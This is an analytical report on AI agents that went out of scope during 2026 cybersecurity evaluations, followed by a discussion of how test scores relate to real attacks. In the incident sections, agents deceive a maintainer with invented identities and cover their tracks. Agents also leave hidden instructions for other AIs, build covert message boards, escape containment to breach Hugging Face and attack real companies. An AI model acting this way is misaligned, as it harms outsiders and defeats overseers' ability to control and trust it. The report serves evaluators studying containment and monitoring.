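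In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find, and offered to work with agents in other runs. Later agents found and reused some accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

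On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the monitoring was not designed to watch the test, so the agents had already been active for some time. AISI's timeline of the most serious case, reproduced by Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another through accounts and messages they left online, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

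According to AISI, the agents were trying to solve the range and kept looking for routes when the intended ones failed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within scope. That error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders online or deceive people. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. It also admits that it didn't revisit its decision about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

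AISI also cautions that it saw few events, under conditions that ordinary users don't have, and that it can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It doesn't know when the agent understood that its targets were real, and the evidence so far is mixed. According to the diagram Willison reproduces, the agent seems to have attacked the project because it wrongly thought the project was part of the task.

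AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, partly because people were careful. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, so the agent gained only brief access to that environment. No agent tried to break out of AISI's own sandbox, the sealed-off machines where the tests ran. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people staying alert.

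Experts disagree about how surprising this was. Willison finds it unsurprising that models attacked real targets when testers had removed the filters and left the network open. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly warns that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research is more worried, because agents from several companies chose unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful. Mitchell and Willison are right that the set-up made an attack of some kind likely, but the set-up explains less well why an agent kept deceiving people after someone had publicly identified its code as malware.

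### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, a week before AISI found its problem, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test. OpenAI was running the test, ExploitGym, with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

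The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server that did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that during training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on this server. The notes grew into a message board where agents from separate runs shared what they had learned, including ways to reach the internet through flaws in the server.

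OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access. According to the company's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, although the people leading the response didn't yet understand what the message board meant. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and regained internet access.

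The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store ExploitGym's solutions. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details that others had left exposed online, together with previously unknown flaws, to run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, so the test itself exposed material that evaluators try to keep secret.

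Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Tasks that looked impossible played a large part in the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents also kept working after they had the correct flag. They had read that the public version of the grader checks how an agent found the flag, and they believed they needed a proper solution to pass. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't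 have improved their scores.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, delayed some of its training runs and reported the server's flaws to its maker. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever it tests or trains a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used the incident to improve the monitor. An alert also achieves little if the people who receive it let the run continue, as happened on 27 June.

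### Breaking out and misusing access

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that people were wrongly treating these cases as one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. In other tests, by Anthropic and Meta, someone had connected the agents to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes that third kind of failure. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, all in an environment run by Irregular. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached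 several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it.

These failures need different remedies. When a model defeats the barriers around it, testers need stronger isolation. AISI's barriers held, so stronger ones would not have helped while its agents still had open internet access. AISI needed to restrict what its agents could do online, while Anthropic and Irregular needed to check that the connection was closed.

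The failures also differ in what they show about the models. OpenAI's agents had to defeat technical controls to get online, and some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. That is fairly clear evidence that they were willing to cross a boundary. Claude's case is harder to judge because the testers gave it false information. AISI's agents were allowed to use the internet, but nothing in the task permitted them to deceive the public.

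One thing would have helped in all these cases. "You just don't test without monitoring," Martin said.

### Who can check the records?

After an incident, the transcripts become the main evidence, but they can be dangerous to share because they may contain working attack methods, stolen passwords or the names of victims. Analysing them also takes care. Hugging Face first tried to study its record of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack material. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Evaluators who use AI to review transcripts should probably have a similar setup ready.

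Companies have therefore let a few outsiders see more than the public can. Two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June, so readers must rely mostly on the company's own account of those warnings.

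Anthropic's case shows why outsiders need the records as well as a summary. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems mostly because they mistook them for simulations. Anthropic (2026) later withdrew that claim as too strong. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue.

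Anthropic has published that transcript so others can check its analysis. In July, it said it couldn't release more without endangering the organisations affected. It has since agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, a much wider review than OpenAI's.

Incidents are also easy to miss when searching records. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because it didn't include all the relevant transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. An evaluator that reports no incidents should therefore say how it looked for them.

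### Tighter tests and what they cost

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. AISI and OpenAI have made similar changes. Most of the new measures make a test safer but less like a real attack.

**Limited network access.** Under Anthropic's rules, the test environment should connect only to the model by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Beforehand, they should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network isolation for risky work, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to let an agent out.

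An agent tested without internet access may perform worse than it would in a real attack. Testers can partly correct for this by allowing approved software and sites, as CAISI does, but the people a real attacker could contact are harder to replace. To test whether a model could trick a software maintainer, testers would need consenting or simulated participants.

**Explicit scope.** Anthropic wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions. It also recommends giving instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that might turn out to be false. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and agent software from its coding product could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the usual rate. However, criminals don't set such limits, and a model that obeys them may not try its most effective route. AISI warns that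 containment shouldn't depend on the model's good behavior.

**Live monitoring.** Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the run and alerts a person. Monitors need to examine actions and network traffic as well as what the model writes. Anthropic also tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims about a simulation as evidence that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

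A false alarm can make a score too low, just as a refusal can, so testers should report how many runs the monitor stopped.

Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution in principle, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. These checks should remove one common reason for agents to look for solutions outside the task, and they also catch broken tasks that distort scores. But strictly requiring a known solution would exclude some of the most informative tests, such as AISI's Zero Energy range, which had no planned solution. It may be better to let the agent report that it can't find a solution and stop. OpenAI is now training its models to do this when a task seems impossible.

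**Halt procedures.** When OpenAI's monitors raise their most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the decision staff made on 27 June to let the run continue. A group of agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes, so automatic blocking seems essential for anything that reaches outside the test. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody responds to an alert.

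These measures take time and make the tests less realistic. A team with only a few days to test a model may struggle to probe the sandbox, check every task and still run enough attempts. Testers can do some of this work before the model arrives, but they can't ask the model to probe the sandbox until then.

### Does "medium sensitivity" still fit?

The information used in these tests is, on average, of about medium sensitivity. Many tests use public flaws and standard tools, but a few rely on classified intelligence or vulnerabilities that have no fix yet, so evaluators should rate each test separately.

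The rating doesn't cover the danger of running the test, which can be high even when the information is ordinary. Anyone could read ExploitGym's paper and code, yet running the test led to a serious breach at another company. A quiz based on classified intelligence, by contrast, would be highly sensitive but almost harmless to run, because the model would only answer questions.

The danger of a running test depends mostly on the model, its safeguards and what it can reach. A weak model might simply fail at a task that would lead a stronger one to attack outsiders. An evaluator therefore needs a second rating for this danger, and should review that rating whenever it tests a more capable model. AISI's decision to allow internet access had been acceptable for earlier models, but keeping it for Mythos 5 was a mistake.

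A separate hazard rating would also affect who should do the work. The independent groups that Thurnherr and colleagues want to fund can still build good tasks, but few could afford to contain the strongest models with their safeguards off. A better-protected facility could run the tasks for them, provided someone there checks the containment as carefully as the score.

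## What does a result say about real attacks?

A test score describes how well a model did on certain tasks. The harm it could do in real attacks also depends on who uses it, what they want, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. Most cyber evaluations measure only the model's skill, its safeguards or both, so people have to judge the other factors themselves.

### The steps from a score to harm

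| Step | What someone has to find out | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do the technical work? | CTFs, cyber ranges |
| Safeguards | Will the deployed system do it for a misuser? | Safeguard tests |
| Access and intent | How many people want to mount this attack, and can they get a model that will help? | Threat intelligence, tests of open-weight models |
| Uplift | How much more do they achieve than with their existing tools? | Human studies, cost comparisons |
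| Defences | Do real targets block the attack, or notice it in time? | Simulated attacks on real organisations, incident records |
| Impact | How much damage does a success cause? | Incident reports, insurance claims |

A simple formula puts the steps together. Suppose N people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and a share A of them can get a model that will help. Each makes n attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success causes damage D on average. The model's extra expected harm per year is then

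ΔH = N × A × (n₁p₁ − n₀p₀) × D

where n₁ and p₁ apply to attackers using the model, and n₀ and p₀ to the same attackers using their existing tools. Safeguards mainly lower A, and defences lower both values of p. The part in brackets is the uplift.

In an invented example, 200 people want to attack small companies and 10% of them can get a helpful model, which leaves 20 attackers. With ordinary tools, each makes 10 attempts a year with a 5% chance of success, so the group succeeds 10 times a year on average. If the model doubles the chance of success to 10%, it adds 10 successes a year. If it leaves the chance at 5% but lets each attacker make 100 attempts, it adds 90, even though nobody has become better at breaking in. A capability test on a difficult target would be good at detecting the first effect but poor at detecting the second.

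The formula leaves out people who might try an attack only because of the model, which would raise N. Severe attacks also need their own calculation, because one attack on a power grid could do more damage than thousands of ordinary ones. The numbers are also very uncertain. If three of the factors could each be off tenfold, the estimate could be off a thousandfold, even if testers measured the model's skill precisely.

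### The case against relying on cyber evaluations

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) made the best-known version of this complaint in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that evaluators had focused mostly on measuring capability, when a risk assessment also has to cover whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they could do with it.

Their case study is about language models as assistants that answer an attacker's questions. They gave frontier models realistic requests for help with cyber work. The models complied with most of the requests, but their answers were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, lower than the compliance rate alone might suggest, because such assistants gave attackers little practical advantage and had limited potential for impact. In the formula, A was high but the difference in brackets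 was small. They recommend that academic researchers work more closely with industry, that evaluators model attackers' behaviour more realistically, and that evaluations include economic measures.

The usual reply is that a success under test conditions, such as taking over a network, still proves the capability exists, whatever attackers currently do. Attackers can change their habits quickly, whereas protections take months to build, and nobody can remove a skill from an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A developer that waited for evidence that attackers were using the capability would often act too late.

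Both arguments seem right, because they concern different steps. The case study's "moderate" rating, based on a chatbot that gave a moderately accurate answer in early 2025, is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that does the whole job. The reasoning behind the rating still applies, since a very capable model adds little harm if no attacker can get it or if it offers nothing cheaper than existing tools.

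Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the reply. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Skills shown in a simulation can therefore work outside it, and a model doesn't always need its most advanced skills to do damage. But these were accidents during testing, so they don't show how many criminals would use such a model or what those criminals would attack.

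### The Zero Energy result

The strongest capability result so far is the one AISI published on 1 December 2026 for its Zero Energy range. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range was meant to test whether a model could discover and exploit a way through a company network that nobody had deliberately made vulnerable. The designers worked out the likely threats beforehand, and experts reviewed the security design.

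The simulated network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

A success is more informative when nobody has planted a route. On The Last Ones, the designers knew that a route existed, so a successful agent showed that it could find and follow one. Nobody could be sure that Zero Energy had a route, so if every model had failed, AISI couldn't have said whether the models were too weak or the network was too secure.

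The agents' goal was to gain control of the part of the network used for research. They had no instructions on how to do it, no login details and no internet access.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even if AISI had counted that run as a failure, the success rate would have been 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that it lacked the skill.

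Most headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Half of its runs took roughly three times as long or longer. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months people spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares the time to solve the test with the time to build it. A fair comparison would use the time skilled human attackers take on the same network.

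For 12 successes in 12 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval starts at about 74%. That lower bound applies to further runs by the same model on the same range. It doesn't mean that the model could take over at least 74% of company networks, because AISI tested only one. If the model could take over only 30% of networks built to this standard, AISI would still have had a 30% chance of building one of those, and all 12 runs might then have succeeded. One run on each of 12 different networks would have given much better evidence about networks in general, but each network takes five months to build, so nobody is likely to build that many.

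How the models succeeded may matter as much as how often they did. They formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. A model that only repeats known techniques should struggle against a network that blocks them, but one that does its own research can look for weaknesses the network's designers missed.

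On 5 November, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. This commercial link is only a small reason to doubt the scores, because AISI ran the tests itself and an agent either gained control of the research systems or didn't.

### What the test conditions rule out

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber help and extra checks on people who want broader access. The result therefore can't show what a member of the public could do with the released product, or how many people trying to misuse it would get past its protections.

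The conclusion that the model has the skill still holds. It matters because an attacker could use the model without those protections by stealing the weights, misusing wider access that OpenAI has approved, or using a jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact.

**No security team was defending the network.** Zero Energy ran automated protection software, and the models succeeded despite it, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI therefore can't say whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage on a live network. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours, which might give an attentive security team plenty of time to act. Evasion was also GPT-6 Astra's weak point in Irregular's separate tests, at 52%.

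How much this condition matters depends on the target, because many organisations don't have an alert team. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gained high-level control at two real critical infrastructure organisations. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that networks without effective defenders exist outside the laboratory, even in organisations where security matters a great deal.

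**The agents started with too much access.** Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that an error in the network's set-up let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, they began where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, so the result doesn't show that either model could have broken in from outside.

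The result still shows that the agents could go from a foothold to control of the research systems. That is a large part of a real intrusion, and attackers have other ways to get a foothold, such as tricking an employee or buying stolen login details. The error arguably makes the range more realistic, because real networks contain mistakes too. But if this mistake is rare, the agents had an advantage that few attackers would have. AISI can't settle the question from the existing runs. According to Thesis9, AISI plans to run the next version from outside the network and, as a separate test, from a foothold inside it.

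Several smaller conditions affect how far the result applies to other networks. The range was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, which AISI notes is unusual today. A larger network would give the agent more to explore but also more possible ways in, so it isn't clear whether the simplification helped or hindered the models. Two other conditions clearly made the range easier to attack. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the systems lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards.

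AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better agent software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. That is true of the model's skill but not of its success in real attacks, where the success rate could be well below 12 out of 12 if the network is defended and fully updated.

AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so we can't infer much about uplift from the result. The cost figures are a starting point for estimating it. At $168 a run, 100 attempts would cost under $17,000, which a small criminal group could afford. But someone would still have to find out how much the same group would spend, and how often it would succeed, without the model.

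### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a company defines in advance and links to particular protections. OpenAI has two main levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical, and it rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can, without help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

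AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second criterion, since the agents were given only a goal and had to work out how to reach it. It can't establish the first, which concerns many real critical systems, because it tested the agents on a single simulated network. OpenAI also gave the rating to GPT-6.2 Sol, which AISI's test did not include.

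Both criteria are weak because they rely on the word "hardened", which has no agreed measure. AISI's network followed many standard defensive practices, but the agents got more access to it than the designers intended. Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, which it found could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but had no success against "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were harder than AISI's. They also show that two competent evaluators could agree on everything a model did but disagree about whether it is Critical. A threshold would be easier to apply if it named the protections a target must have.

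Thresholds are defined only by capability, so a company can act before it knows anything about attackers or uplift. GPT-6 Astra did well enough in OpenAI's preliminary tests before release that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason to act. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company temporarily slowed development, isolated its test environments, restricted the models' network and tool access, and better protected their weights. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. The company was responding to the Hugging Face break-in at the same time, so the threshold was not the only reason for these measures.

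When a model crosses a threshold, the company knows it needs stronger protections, but not how strong they have to be. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra widely depends on the later steps, particularly on keeping attackers from using the model. For example, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. Zero Energy can't show whether measures like this are enough, because AISI removed the safeguards before testing.

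Timing also limits how useful an outside result is. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI published its system card with the Critical rating on 17 November, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. The public therefore got independent support for the rating two weeks after OpenAI announced it. This helps people check a company's honesty, but it came too late to help outsiders who wanted to comment before the release.

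### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC instead had to decide what to tell the organisations that might be attacked. It responded on the day of AISI's announcement with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

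According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), the advice is for organisations to redo any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix flaws within hours of finding them, and retire old systems they can no longer maintain. Haigh also judged it possible, and even likely, that the newest models could break into some UK organisations' networks, given the standard of security the NCSC usually sees.

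Haigh's judgement draws on the NCSC's knowledge of how real networks compare with the single network in AISI's test, which the test itself couldn't provide. It is still an informed estimate, because nobody ran the models against those organisations. It seems reasonable, since plenty of organisations are less well protected than Zero Energy was.

The NCSC also expects the skill to spread. Drawing on AISI's work, it says that open-weight models usually trail the best models by four to six months. If that lag is counted from the publication of GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, a comparable open model would appear between mid-March and mid-May 2027. Anyone could then run it without safeguards, which would make the first of Zero Energy's conditions much less reassuring.

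The advice doesn't require much confidence in any of these estimates. An organisation might have a 5% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $2 million. If it can halve that chance for $30,000, it saves $50,000 on average, so the work is worth doing even if AI adds no risk. Haigh says the measures are familiar and only the urgency is new. Holding back a model causes far larger losses for its developer and legitimate users, so that decision needs better evidence about safeguards, uplift and defences than the NCSC needed for its advice.

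### What real attacks show so far

Evidence from actual attacks covers the steps that capability tests miss, because the attackers, targets and defenders are all real. So far it suggests that AI is changing how many attacks people can make more than how clever those attacks are. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, NCSC considers AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. In the formula, that would mostly raise the number of attempts, n.

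The NCSC's reports changed over the autumn. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, warned of a possible surge in incidents, while officials acknowledged that exploitation had not yet risen in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

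These statements can all be true. Attackers may have started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks much faster than the total. Organisations also take time to discover and report an intrusion, so the agency may not have known in early November about all the intrusions in October.

The real attacks look quite unlike Zero Energy. Attackers are using agent tools that security professionals originally built for authorised testing, together with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, likewise describes the activity as fast and large in scale, but aimed at simple, well-understood flaws. He warns that it could still overwhelm organisations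 without strong operational discipline. Simple methods can also reach important targets, as investigators have reportedly linked one of these agent tools to an attack on the European Commission.

This pattern supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point about adoption, that attackers' choices this year depend more on price and ease of access than on what the best model can do. So results for cheap open-weight models on weakly defended ranges, such as The Last Ones, may be a better guide to current attacks than Zero Energy is. Evaluators who want to predict ordinary crime should probably spend more time on the cheapest model that can do the job, and measure how many targets it can attack for a fixed sum.

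### Flaws found and flaws exploited

Counts of software flaws provide another check. In Martin's early November report, Horne said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

Exploitation had not risen to match discovery, but it may still have grown, only more slowly. Suppose researchers find 10,000 flaws one year and attackers exploit 2% of them, which is 200. If researchers find 20,000 the next year and the share falls to 1.5%, attackers exploit 300. The number of attacks wouldn't necessarily rise by 50% too. Each exploited flaw is counted once, whether a single attacker used it once or criminals used it against thousands of companies, so the count can rise while the number of incidents stays flat.

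The number of flaws found is also ambiguous. Researchers and software makers found and reported most of them, using the same skill that AISI measures, but for defence. Each repair removes an opportunity for attackers if the people who run the software install it. But attackers can also learn from the repair where the flaw was, which puts organisations that are slow to install it at greater risk than before.

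According to Martin, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in a September blog post that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defences lag behind. This is plausible because defenders have more to lose from a mistake. If an attacker's agent crashes a victim's server, the attacker loses one attempt, but a hospital whose own defensive agent does the same may have to turn patients away, so it will want a person to approve each change.

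### Connecting tests to attacks

Incident records have weaknesses that controlled tests don't. They are available only after the damage is done. An organisation can't report an intrusion it never noticed, as CISA's exercise illustrates, and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. The most skilful attacks are probably the most likely to be missing, so the NCSC's finding that attackers exploit only familiar flaws may partly reflect which attacks people detect.

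Authorised attacks on real organisations could fill some of the gap between the two kinds of evidence. Whitehouse describes a scheme that the NCSC launched in November 2026 to help critical organisations test their defences with simulated attacks. If some of these exercises used AI agents, with the owner's consent and the security team on duty, they would measure things Zero Energy couldn't, such as how often defenders notice the agent and how far it gets before they do. SpecterOps already plans to use OpenAI's cyber models in authorised testing for its customers. If the results were published without customers' names, readers would learn more about defences than they would from another test on a simulated network. Given the escapes of July 2026, the testers would need very firm limits on what the agents could reach.

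The next year should also show how well capability tests predict attacks. If open-weight models match Astra in 2027 and investigators then start to find AI intrusions that use original methods against well-protected networks, Zero Energy will have given defenders several months' warning. If such models arrive and attackers only exploit the same flaws faster, a lack of skill was not holding them back, and evaluators will have to look more closely at cost, access and intent.
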